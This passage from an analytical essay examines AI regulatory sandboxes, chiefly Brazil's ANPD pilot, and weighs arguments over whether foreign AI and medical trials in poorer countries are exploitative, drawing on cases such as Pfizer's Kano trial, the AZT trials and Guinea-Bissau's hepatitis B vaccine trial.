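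Regulatory sandboxes are often planned but not yet running. Kenya's data protection commissioner was preparing one for digital lenders in 2025 (*Incubation hubs and AI guidelines now a must for digital lenders*, The Standard). An AI sandbox was still only a recommendation in April 2026, when participants at a meeting in Nairobi proposed one lasting 90 days (Kamau, 2026, *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox*). Brazil is further along. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, is testing AI systems from three companies and has published enough to show how each step works.

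A regulator first decides who can enter a sandbox. The ANPD's call of June 2025 offered public and private bodies up to three places for 20 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. The draft rules, which ANPD director Miriam Wimmer reviewed in *Voto Nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD* (2024), award points for novelty, social benefit and techniques that make automated decisions easier to understand, with extra points for generative AI projects, public bodies and start-ups. Metatext, which makes security software for AI agents, came first, and Synapse AI, whose system manages railway passenger flow, came second. Prevvine, which develops a medical chatbot, finished fourth in the ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025*, a tenth of a point behind the third-placed company, but later took the third place in the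 tests.

Next, the regulator says which rules it will relax. A Brazilian law of 2021 lets agencies suspend rules for a sandbox if they specify which ones and for how long. The ANPD suspended none. Companies must still obey the data protection law in full, but enforcement is gentler. If the tests reveal a violation, the company gets advice and no penalty, provided it has acted in good faith and promptly follows the ANPD's guidance. People whose data a company mishandles keep their rights under that law. El Salvador's statute, by contrast, shields registered developers from liability.

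Supervision takes up most of the work. ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* divides it into six cycles, which a team from the University of São Paulo runs with the ANPD. From the second cycle on, each has the same sequence:

- Before the tests, the company describes its system, the data it uses, its limits and any changes since the last cycle.
- During the tests, the team runs trials suited to that product and rates the risks. In tests with the university's own evaluation software, the company may not update its system midway, because nobody could then tell which version had produced the results.
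- Afterwards, the team writes an opinion on each company, which sets the tasks for the next cycle.

The team compares a company's claims with its documents and with the test results. It then records whether each safeguard is in place, under way, planned, or unproven.

The draft rules protect consumers mainly by excluding projects that test on the market or with the general public. They also require companies to inform the people whose data they use. Taking part does not certify that a company complies with the law. Metatext is working with synthetic data (artificial records made for testing), and Synapse replaces identifying details with codes. For Prevvine, the team planned to have five health professionals from different parts of Brazil each ask the chatbot 30 questions.

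Each company must also plan its exit before testing starts. The plan covers the timetable for closing down, what happens to the personal data, and how someone will check that the company has kept its promises. Under the draft rules, the company has 30 days to tell the people concerned that the project has ended. The ANPD publishes a report on each cycle and will publish a final one with recommendations for regulation, leaving out trade secrets. In *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm TozziniFreire expected the sandbox to end in December 2026.

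### What the Brazilian regulator has learned so far

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and included no full tests. According to ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, the teams needed three rounds of adjustments to connect Prevvine's chatbot to the evaluation software, and Metatext had to narrow what it would test before it could take part. Companies also emailed documents to the project's coordinator when they should have used a shared platform. These problems are minor, but a regulator that had gone straight to inspecting a whole industry would have run into them many times.

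The second cycle produced findings, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100*. The team scored each company out of 100 on a framework built from UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. The largest share of the points, 20, is for human dignity and fundamental rights, while security counts for 10. Prevvine had given itself 89, but the outside reviewers gave it 60. They also rejected its claim to have anonymised some of its data. The data were only pseudonymised, meaning someone could still link them back to individuals, so the data protection law still applied in full.

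This is useful to a regulator because many AI rules, including El Salvador's, rely at least partly on companies to assess themselves. Prevvine's case suggests that companies can rate themselves far too generously, and that it is worth checking the label "anonymous". It is only one company, though, and some of the 29-point gap may reflect missing paperwork rather than a worse product.

The tests provide much less evidence about how well the products serve people. If five professionals ask 30 questions each and none of the 150 answers is dangerous, we can conclude only that the true rate of dangerous answers is probably below about 2% (the usual approximation is three divided by the number of trials). A 2% rate would be alarming for a medical chatbot with thousands of users. The approximation also assumes that the questions resemble those that real users would ask.

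The ANPD has made its sandbox safe by keeping the public out, but it has also given up most of what supporters of the inclusion argument want. The Brazilian government's own guide, which Wimmer quotes, describes sandboxes as tests in a real environment with users and consumers. The ANPD's version is closer to a laboratory inspection. It can reveal a false privacy claim, but it would take a proper trial to show whether passengers get home faster or whether patients who use the chatbot get better care.

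It is also too early to say whether the results will change any rules. Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by August 2026, so the sandbox could still influence the final law. Another regulator, the Federal Council of Medicine, adopted its own AI rules in February 2026, a month before the sandbox's tests began, and banned AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

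### What financial sandboxes have shown

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer, and the best-known evidence is about how much capital firms raise. In their 2020 paper *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues found that firms that entered the British financial regulator's sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. They attribute this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

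That helps start-ups, and perhaps countries that want more of them, but it does not show that customers were better off. Investors may fund a firm because its product is sound, or because they take the regulator's attention as a sign of approval. To measure the effect on the public, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses or prices among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

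Evidence on what regulators learn is thinner and less encouraging. In 2019, a United Nations working group on financial technology and researchers at the University of Cambridge reviewed sandboxes in *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech*. They found that sandboxes were complex to set up and costly to run, and that regulators could have answered most of their questions without live testing. They considered sandboxes neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing financial services to more people. AI may be different, because a chatbot's behaviour is harder to judge from documents than a loan's terms are. But before setting up a sandbox, a regulator with a small budget should ask whether a few meetings with the company, or an outside audit, would answer its questions.

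### Few staff, close relationships

Critics doubt that the regulators who most need to learn have the resources to supervise anyone. The Brazilian authority is better resourced than most in lower-income countries, but it is still behind with its ordinary work. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reported in November that it had not concluded 78% of its sanction cases. Its own supervision team for the sandbox began with two people. The University of São Paulo supplied thirteen researchers, in addition to the health professionals and two foreign consultants. That is roughly five supervisors per company, though few are likely to work on it full time, and no regulator could watch a whole market at that ratio.

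Defenders can reply that borrowing expertise from a university is a good solution, and that a small test is supposed to produce lessons that make later supervision cheaper. The ANPD is trying to keep some of that expertise by building its own AI centre (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). These replies are fair for Brazil but less convincing for a country without a strong computer science department, where the outside experts might have to come from the companies or from abroad.

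A regulator may also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. Sandboxes create this risk because officials meet the companies often and want the project to succeed. In its first report, the ANPD welcomed the growing closeness between the companies and the university team. In the second cycle, Synapse scored 45 points, below the 50 the framework requires for continuing, but the ANPD let it stay on certain conditions. Wimmer's changes to the draft rules could raise or lower the risk of capture. She removed a clause that would have let the ANPD's board end the sandbox at any time, and added a right for companies to respond before the authority excludes them. She also removed a ban on enforcement officials joining the committee that runs the sandbox. These officials could use what the committee learns in later inspections, but they could also become reluctant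 to punish companies they have spent months advising.

The evidence for capture in Brazil is weak so far. Reviewers captured by Prevvine would probably not have taken 29 points off its score. Keeping Synapse in the tests is also defensible, because expelling it would have stopped the tests without necessarily stopping the product, and a regulator learns a lot from systems that do badly. Outsiders can criticise the decision because the ANPD published both the score and the pass mark. If Synapse is still below 50 at the end and faces no consequences, the suspicion of capture will be much harder to dismiss.

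Where the regulator is weaker, the case for a sandbox depends on what would happen without one. If the products are already on sale and nobody inspects them, examining three of them closely is an improvement, provided that the companies get little in exchange. Brazil, for example, gave up only the threat of penalties for problems that the tests uncover. A country that offers companies immunity from lawsuits and then cannot supervise them leaves its residents worse off than if it had done nothing.

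Time is also a constraint. Brazil took about four and a half months to get from the start of its preparatory cycle to the last recorded results meeting of its second cycle. Kenya's proposed sandbox would last 90 days, so it could close before officials had any results unless they did most of the preparation beforehand.

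## The case that such pilots are extractive

Some critics argue that companies often choose a poor country because people there cannot easily refuse a test or sue over one. The company takes home the data and whatever it has learned, while local people live with any harm the test did. These critics say that talk of inclusion and local learning mostly makes the arrangement look respectable.

### Ethics dumping and data colonialism

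In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) place software trials in a long history of experiments on people with little power to object. British colonies served as laboratories for new medical practices, and in the Tuskegee study American health officials observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Beta-testing, which means running an early version of a system with real users to find its faults, is routine in the software industry. Mohamed and colleagues consider it exploitative when an organisation tests abroad specifically because the other country lacks safeguards, or because the test would break the law at home. They pair this practice, known as ethics dumping, with "ethics shirking", which means doing no more to protect people than the law demands.

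Ethics dumping is a fairly narrow charge, because a critic has to show both that the host's rules are weaker and that the sponsor went there for that reason. xAI's programme in El Salvador may not qualify, even though the Salvadoran government advertises its light rules, because American schools can probably use AI tutors too. Ethics shirking is easier to prove, since anyone can compare what a sponsor did with what the law required.

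Two of the examples in *Decolonial AI* come from rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed its predictive algorithms for child welfare at Māori families, and the data company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. These cases suggest that whether a group is used for testing depends more on its political weakness than on its country's income.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) focuses more on who owns the technology. Colonial governments ruled by force, whereas today's technology companies gain influence by supplying the software and infrastructure that a society depends on. Birhane argues that these companies treat people as "raw material free for the taking", and that imported systems crowd out local ones. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images.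 In Birhane's view, this gave the company authority over what counts as knowledge about Africans.

Birhane presents the profits of Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company behind a huge mobile-money service, as wealth leaving poor communities. The company reported a profit of 620 million dollars in 2019 and paid it out to shareholders. But by the same account, the Kenyan government owned 35% of the company, so a good part of the money went to the Kenyan state, though not necessarily to the customers who had paid the fees.

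Couldry and Mejias (2018) make the broadest claim in *Data colonialism*, arguing that companies now appropriate daily life by turning it into data, much as colonial powers appropriated land and resources. This happens in London as well as in Lagos, so their theory gives no special reason to object to a pilot in Lagos.

These differences affect what would count as a solution. A company could avoid ethics dumping by following its home country's rules wherever it tests. Birhane would still object if the test left a country more dependent on a foreign supplier, however careful the consent forms were. For Couldry and Mejias, moving the pilot to a rich country would change little, because the company would still be turning people's lives into a commodity. The ethics-dumping argument is the most practical for a government deciding whether to admit a particular pilot, because the government can check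 the rules and the sponsor's conduct.

### How experts describe extraction

Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, about the risks and opportunities of AI in a culture each knew well. Extraction was one of four risks that came up repeatedly. As well as the collection of personal data, the experts described companies taking cultural knowledge and creative work without meaningful consent, then stripping away the context that gave it meaning.

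The other three risks were related. Communities had little say in the design of systems they were expected to use. Workers who labelled data or moderated content did badly paid and sometimes disturbing work with little protection. AI systems also failed to reflect local languages and knowledge, and one participant complained that no chatbot answered in Swahili.

The complaint about language complicates the critics' case, because people who want a good Swahili chatbot also want companies to collect Swahili data and test the result with Swahili speakers, though on better terms than they offer now. Keeping out every foreign pilot would address the complaint about extraction but worsen the language problem. The participants also saw opportunities, such as access to services and support for learning, especially where communities could shape the technology.

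The study cannot show how common extractive pilots are, because it covers AI in general, ten of its fourteen participants worked in universities or research, and only 17 of the 62 people the team identified agreed to take part. It is better evidence of what "extraction" means to informed people outside the main centres of AI development.

### Pfizer in Kano

The best-known precedent comes from medicine. In 1996 northern Nigeria had a meningitis epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. The American drug company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital in Kano to test Trovan, a new antibiotic that children could take by mouth. About 200 sick children took part, and half received Trovan while the other half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, and some survivors were left deaf, blind, paralysed or brain-damaged.

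Nobody seriously disputes these facts, or that the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières was treating meningitis patients at the same hospital with a proven drug. The argument is about consent, ethical approval and the cause of the injuries. Families said nobody had told them their children were in an experiment or that they could have the proven treatment instead. Pfizer said the families had agreed orally and the Nigerian authorities had approved the trial. Nigerian doctors later said the hospital had no ethics committee at the time and someone had backdated the letter of approval.

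The families also accused Pfizer of giving the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that the dose was adequate and that meningitis had caused the deaths and disabilities. Meningitis often causes both, and the two groups had almost the same number of deaths, so the trial provides no good evidence that Trovan killed anyone. But if the ceftriaxone dose was too low, the comparison was unfair.

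A panel of Nigerian medical experts concluded in 2001 that the trial had been illegal, but its report stayed secret until the *Washington Post* obtained a copy in 2006. The families sued in the United States, where a lower court twice dismissed their case. In 2009 an appeals court allowed it to proceed, holding that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. Pfizer settled with Kano's state government for $75 million that year and with the families in 2011, without admitting wrongdoing. Distrust caused by the trial probably also contributed to Kano's 2003 boycott of polio vaccination, which put children who had not been in the trial at risk.

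Kano supports the critics on some points more than others. Pfizer had a legitimate reason to choose Kano, since it needed to test a meningitis drug where there were many patients. Weak oversight does not explain that choice, but it does help explain how the company could start the trial within weeks, during an emergency, with such poor records of consent. The families could sue, but the last settlement took some fifteen years. An AI company's users might find it harder to get redress, because they may never learn that an algorithm affected them, whereas a hospital knows which patients took which drug.

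### Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that became notorious in 2018 for using data taken from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Mohamed and colleagues call its African work "a clear example of ethics dumping". In their account, the company tested tools in the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. They say it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weak, and that its systems interfered with the elections and damaged social cohesion.

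The company worked in both countries. In Nigeria, a wealthy supporter of President Goodluck Jonathan paid for a campaign against his challenger, Muhammadu Buhari, that included a graphically violent video. Former employees said the company was also offered hacked information about Buhari's health, but the company denied using hacked material. Jonathan lost the election. In Kenya, an executive boasted to undercover reporters from Channel 4 News that the company had run nearly every part of President Uhuru Kenyatta's campaigns. Kenyatta's party said it had hired the parent company only for branding. Kenyatta stayed in office, but nobody has shown that the company's work decided the result, and its executives had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

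The motive is harder to establish. Kenya had no general data protection law until 2019 and Nigeria had no such act until 2023, so the opportunity existed. But a consultancy also goes where clients will pay it, and that alone could explain both contracts. The dates also weaken the claim about testing. The work on Kenya's 2017 election came after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016, so it cannot have been a rehearsal for either, though the Nigerian campaign could have been.

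This case is therefore weaker evidence of ethics dumping than Mohamed and colleagues suggest, but it better supports another of their points, that the company's conduct attracted international attention only after it had affected Western elections. The company collapsed in 2018, before any court in Nigeria or Kenya had ruled on what it did there. Voters in those countries never received compensation or an authoritative account of how their data had been used.

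### When a deal that helps both sides is still unfair

Many AI pilots are harder to judge than the Kano case, in which children may have been harmed, because the host population gets some benefit from them. They might still be exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) says that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and that the victim can end up better off than before. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed the best-known account of this kind of exploitation in 1996.

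Suppose a company wants to test a diagnostic chatbot in a town with one overworked clinic. The data and lessons are worth 100 to the company after its costs. The town gets free consultations, worth 5 after accounting for the risk of bad advice. The town accepts because it would otherwise get nothing.

An unequal split does not prove exploitation, even if the numbers look lopsided. A hiker dying of thirst in the desert might pay a stranger 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at a million dollars, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain from the sale, yet most people would say the stranger is the exploiter.

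Wertheimer's test is to ask what the two sides would have agreed to in a competitive market where both were well informed and neither was under undue pressure. Suppose several companies wanted to test chatbots in the town, and the town knew what its data was worth and could turn them all down without hardship. One company might then have offered a five-year licence, insurance for injured patients and a share of future revenue, raising the town's gain to 40. For simplicity, assume that each unit the town gains reduces the company's gain by one.

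| | Company's gain | Town's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot on the terms offered | 100 | 5 |
| Pilot on fair terms | 65 | 40 |

The company can truthfully say that the town is 5 better off than it would have been without the pilot. The critic instead compares the offer with the fair terms, and objects that the company used the town's ignorance and weak position to keep 35 that should have gone to the town.

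Wertheimer's test has a weakness that matters for poor countries. If fifty equally suitable towns competed for one company, even a fair market might drive the town's gain down to 5, and Wertheimer would not call the deal exploitative. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer considers only the terms of the deal and ignores how rich or poor the two sides otherwise are. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds this too conservative.

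Some theorists, such as Hillel Steiner, look at history instead. Steiner argues that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice lets one side gain more, and makes the other gain less, than they otherwise would have. Decolonial critics can draw on this account because they trace the weak bargaining position of many countries to colonial rule. But an unjust past is not enough by itself to make a deal exploitative. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to replace it, the builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. So a critic who points to colonial history still has to show that it made the terms of a given pilot worse.

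### If staying away is allowed, why is coming wrong?

Suppose the company has no duty to test anything in the town. If it stays at home, both sides get 0 and few people would blame it. If it comes on the terms it offered, the company gets 100 and the town gets 5. How can it be worse to give the town a small benefit than to give it nothing? The *non-worseness claim* is that coming cannot be worse than staying away, provided that the company had a right to stay away, both sides gain and consent, and no outsider is harmed. *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* (Malmqvist, 2016) sets out the same puzzle for clinical trials. Ethical norms do not require sponsors to move a trial to a developing country, even if participants there would benefit, but they forbid exploiting the participants once it has moved.

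Many AI pilots do not meet the conditions, so the non-worseness claim cannot be used to defend them. Families in the Latin American country that scores children for risk never agreed to the scoring, and El Salvador's liability shield can leave an injured bystander without a claim. The puzzle does arise for something like the clinic's chatbot, if the patients understand what they are using and nobody else is affected.

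A few philosophers who accept the claim conclude that exploitation of this kind is less wrong than it looks, while others conclude that staying away is worse than it looks. Joe Horton holds the second view, as Muñoz explains in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Horton argues that people must prevent a serious harm to someone when they can do so without leaving themselves or anyone else worse off. The company could give the town nearly all of its 100 and still break even, so on his view both exploiting the town and ignoring it are wrong.

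Horton's answer fits the invented numbers, but it awkwardly implies that every company that could break even by helping some distant clinic avoid serious harm would be acting wrongly if it didn't help. Muñoz instead objects that a deal on which the stronger party breaks even may not be available. Companies rarely know in advance what a pilot will be worth, so they often could not identify such a deal even if they wanted to.

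Muñoz's own answer starts from another case, in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You may stay out, because saving either child would crush your arms. But if you go in and could save both without further injury, you may not save only one, because the injury that excused you from going in does not excuse leaving the second child. In the same way, the company's right to keep its money and stay at home does not include a right to come and impose an unfair deal.

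The two cases differ somewhat, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while fair terms cost the company 35. But the company would still make 65, so fair terms would not leave it worse off than staying at home. It would give up only the profit that the town's weak position made possible, and it is hard to see why a right to stay away should protect that profit. Muñoz's answer is therefore the most convincing of the three for pilots that remain profitable on fair terms, but it is less helpful when fair terms would eliminate the sponsor's gain.

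Muñoz has to give up the principle that a permissible act is always better than a wrong one, which many people find obvious. Philosophers still disagree about this principle. In *Better but Wrong*, Faraci (2025) argues that some apparent conflicts between a version of it and ordinary moral beliefs are not real.

### Whether anyone should stop an unfair pilot

Even if the company acts wrongly, that alone does not justify a government ban on the pilot. Wertheimer separates how wrong an exploitative deal is from whether outsiders should interfere with it. If a ban makes the company leave, the town loses its gain of 5 and is as poor as it was before the pilot.

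A government can get better terms if the sponsor gains enough to share more. Suppose it requires any such pilot to be worth at least 40 to the town. A company that expects to gain 100 on its original terms will still come, because it keeps 65, but one that expects only 20 will leave. Even the first company may leave if a similar town across the border will accept 5. A minimum therefore works best when the sponsor needs this particular place, perhaps for its language or its patient records, or when neighbouring countries set the same minimum. Supporters of conditional pilots have proposed similar fair-benefit rules.

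The critics therefore make a better case for what sponsors owe than for poor countries turning sponsors away. A clinic may prefer a mediocre chatbot on unfair terms to no chatbot, and anyone who wants to forbid the deal should explain what the clinic will get instead.

### Does this view deny people agency?

Defenders of pilots can make the sharper complaint that critics treat Africans and Latin Americans as passive. El Salvador's legislature chose its AI law, and Brazil's regulator designed its own sandbox and picked the companies. An American or British academic who calls such choices colonial is overruling elected governments and local experts, much as colonial officials once did.

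Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. They want communities and engineers to develop systems together. Birhane says explicitly that the target is a business model that large technology companies impose, not AI in general or even all AI from the West. One of Birhane's examples of useful AI is a system that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants.

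Many of the objections also come from the host countries. Nigerian experts called the Kano trial illegal, and Nigerian governments took Pfizer to court. A Salvadoran doctors' union leader made the complaint about a "testing lab". A defense of these pilots based on local agency should consider the local people who objected as well as those who agreed.

A government exercises only limited agency when it agrees to a deal because the alternative is nothing. A thirsty hiker who pays a very high price for water makes a free and sensible choice, but the price is still unfair. Some governments can refuse, as India, Indonesia and South Africa did at the 2019 G20 summit when they declined to sign an international declaration on data flows that they thought neglected their interests. But those are large countries with markets that companies want to enter. A small country has less to bargain with, and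 its officials may not know what their citizens' data is worth to the other side.

The objection that critics ignore the host country's agency succeeds against those who infer exploitation only from the fact that the company is foreign and the host is poor. If the host government wrote the terms, can see the results and can end the test, critics need to identify a term that a better-informed or less desperate host would have refused. But the government's agency is a poor answer to residents' complaints if it signed on their behalf and they had no say.

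## The case for allowing pilots only on conditions

If an unfair pilot is wrong because of its terms, a government can try to change the terms and keep the pilot. Medical research ethicists have taken roughly this position for decades. On this view, running a test in Malawi is not wrong in itself, but a company that does so has obligations to the people there. Doctors and ethicists have argued since the 1990s about what those obligations are.

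### What the codes require

The best-known code is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published more detailed guidelines in 2016. A European project on ethics dumping produced the TRUST Code in 2018. It covers every kind of research in poorer settings, so it can apply to a software trial unrelated to health. None of these codes is a law, but states, funders and journals can make them binding.

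All three require research to be responsive, meaning it must address a need of the host population. The 2024 declaration allows research with vulnerable groups only if they stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include such a group only if they cannot do the work with a less vulnerable one, or if leaving the group out would deepen its disadvantage. A diagnostic chatbot for Malawian clinics could meet the responsiveness requirement, but X-ray software tested in Malawi for sale only in Germany would not.

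Ethicists disagree about what the host population should get if the product works. Under the "reasonable availability" standard, it should get the product itself, and CIOMS asks sponsors to make every effort to provide it. In 2002 a group that included the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed "fair benefits" instead. They discussed a hepatitis A vaccine trial with about 40,000 Thai children, after which the Thai government seemed unlikely to buy the vaccine for everyone. They argued that a community might reasonably prefer other benefits, such as better clinics or trained staff, and should be free to bargain for them. They also wanted a public record of past deals so that communities could compare offers.

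In *Research at the Auction Block* (2010), Alex London and Kevin Zollman objected to the fair benefits standard because poor communities would bid against one another and end up with very little, like the fifty towns competing for one chatbot company. Fair benefits still seems a better standard for AI than access to the tested product, because a free licence for a chatbot may be worth little once newer ones appear. But the standard needs a minimum benefit that no community can bargain away.

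The declaration also requires treatment and compensation for people harmed by the research. Under the CIOMS guidelines, they don't have to prove negligence, and researchers may not ask them to waive these rights. El Salvador does nearly the opposite by shielding registered AI developers from liability.

Post-trial access means that participants can keep using what a trial tested after the trial ends. Sponsors, health systems or governments must arrange it in advance for participants who still need a treatment that worked, and researchers must tell people about this when asking for consent.

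The most disputed condition is the standard of care, meaning what researchers owe the comparison group. The declaration requires them to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if they have compelling scientific reasons and nobody faces an added risk of serious or irreversible harm. Much of the dispute goes back to a set of HIV trials.

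### The AZT trials

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from 25.5% to 8.3%. Women took pills during pregnancy and had an infusion during labour, and their babies took the drug for six weeks. It cost about 800 dollars per pregnancy, many times what most African governments spent on a person's health in a year. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, mostly against a placebo.

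Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted 15 trials in developing countries, nine of them funded by the US government, in which some or all of the women would get no HIV drugs. They wanted researchers to compare the short course with the full one, as one team in Thailand was doing. They also cited data from the original trial suggesting that shorter treatment worked about as well, which made a placebo harder to justify.

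Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, agreed, arguing that researchers owe the comparison group the best known treatment wherever they work. The reply that these women would have got no treatment anyway reminded her of the Tuskegee study, whose defenders had said the same about the men it left untreated.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies funding the trials, replied a few weeks later that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing, because their patients were getting no treatment. If 15% of babies were infected after the short course and 8% after the full course, a minister would still not know whether the local rate without treatment was 16% or 30%, and so whether the short course was worth buying. The full course might also work differently in women who were anaemic or who breastfed. They also quoted Edward Mbidde,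 a Ugandan research official, who insisted that Ugandans were conducting the Ugandan trials for their own people.

In February 1998, a placebo trial in Bangkok found that a short course of zidovudine cut mother-to-child HIV transmission from 18.9% to 9.4%, and sponsors soon dropped the placebo from other trials. The trial gave the quick, useful answer that defenders of placebo trials had promised. But in 2000 a Thai team showed that a trial could also produce useful results without a placebo, by comparing different lengths of treatment.

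Both sides largely agreed on the facts. The defenders found the women in the placebo group no worse off than women outside the trial, while the critics compared them with women who got the drug. The defenders' comparison becomes less persuasive as the drug gets cheaper and easier to give, because the researcher then has less excuse for not giving it.

### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

The same argument arose again in December 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the University of Southern Denmark about $1.6 million for a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau. Abene (2025) reported that the grant was unsolicited and single-source, so no other researchers competed for it. The university's Bandim Health Project, which has worked in the country since 1978, would run the trial.

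Guinea-Bissau first vaccinates babies against hepatitis B at six weeks. The World Health Organization recommends a dose at birth as well, because mothers can pass on the virus during delivery. The government had decided to add that dose by 2028. The January version of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) describes a plan to enrol at least 14,500 newborns before then. All would get the usual tuberculosis and polio vaccines, but only half would get the birth dose.

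The birth dose was already known to prevent hepatitis B. The researchers wanted to find out whether it also makes babies more or less likely to catch other infections. They planned mainly to count deaths and hospital admissions for infection in the first six weeks, and expected 4% of babies without the dose to die or be admitted. The trial was large enough to detect a rise of about 24% or a fall of about 22% in that rate.

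WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, issued in February 2026, called it unethical to withhold the dose. WHO saw no credible sign of danger from the vaccine that would justify the risk of withholding it, and did not accept scarcity as a reason to do so. WHO also expected biased results because the trial had no placebo. Mothers would know whether their baby had received the dose, and a worried mother may take her child to hospital sooner.

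In Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), the researchers replied that no child would get fewer vaccines than national policy provided, and half would get one more. A rough calculation shows why the two sides could see the same trial so differently. A survey from 2014–2016 found the virus in about 15% of women in the capital, and a review of earlier trials found that the birth dose prevents 72% of transmission from mothers. The calculation also assumes that one in ten babies of infected mothers would catch the virus without the dose, and its results rise or fall in proportion to that figure.

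| | Preventable infections among 14,500 babies |
|---|---|
| No trial, no birth dose | about 157 |
| The trial as planned | about 78 |
| Birth dose for every baby | 0 |

The researchers could argue that their trial would halve the number of preventable infections, while WHO could object that about 78 babies would catch a serious disease even though the people studying them had the vaccine available.

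WHO has the better argument. Defenders of the AZT trials could say that the full treatment was out of reach and that they were testing a substitute poor countries could afford. But the hepatitis B vaccine is cheap, and the government had already chosen it. The researchers could also have tested mothers for the virus, vaccinated the exposed babies and randomized only the others. The January plan excluded babies of known carriers and vaccinated them at once, but it did not include routine screening of mothers.

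The researchers worried about diagnosing mothers they could not promise to treat. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the mothers' babies should go without a vaccine. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a list of replies to critics, also mentions that screening might affect recruitment and statistical power, which is a weak reason to accept preventable infections.

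Their strongest defence was clinical equipoise, the principle that a trial is ethical when experts honestly disagree about which option is better. Bandim Health Project's *Ethical questions about the planned hepatitis B birth dose trial in Guinea-Bissau* applies it to the vaccine's overall effect on health. But an outcome measured at six weeks could not establish that overall effect, because much of the damage from hepatitis B appears decades later, as cirrhosis or liver cancer.

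### Who stopped it

The national ethics committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025. Three weeks later soldiers took power, and a new health minister, Quinhin Nantote, became responsible for handling the dispute. Cullinan (2026), in *‘Suspended or Cancelled’*, reports that Nantote halted the trial in January. Nantote first said the committee had not met about the trial, then said the committee lacked the technical resources to approve it. The country's director-general of public health said there had been no national approval meeting, according to Devex's *Guinea-Bissau still debating controversial US hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

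BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”* reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, announced that the trial was cancelled because it exploited vaccine shortages, while the American funders insisted it would go ahead. Magda Robalo, a former health minister of Guinea-Bissau, objected that "we are not second-level citizens" (IBTimes UK, *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*).

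In the August version of the plan, also titled Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), the researchers added a placebo, hepatitis B and HIV tests for mothers, and a section on post-trial access. The national ethics committee approved the changes in July, and the Danish university gave its approval in October.

The government still refused. Nantote said in October that the suspension remained in force, and police raided the project's premises and seized vaccines. The trial had been cancelled by early November, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a reprinted BBC report. One of the researchers said the trial had failed to get government approval and called this a setback for African science. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026),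 a reprinted Al Jazeera report, reports that an official inquiry into safety standards was continuing. Officials are considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027.

Ethics review worked poorly in this case. Only one committee had approved the January plan, and its country's health minister doubted that the committee was able to judge it. Danish committees do not review studies conducted entirely abroad, although the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires approval in both the sponsoring and the host country. The Danish university's committee assessed the revised plan, but its opinion was only advisory, and a dean made the decision.

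Publicity had more effect. WHO's representative in the country told the BBC that WHO became concerned after receiving questions about the trial and finding no public protocol. The researchers had given practical and ethical reasons for leaving out screening and a placebo, but within months of the criticism they had added both. Outside criticism can therefore improve a trial if critics can read its protocol.

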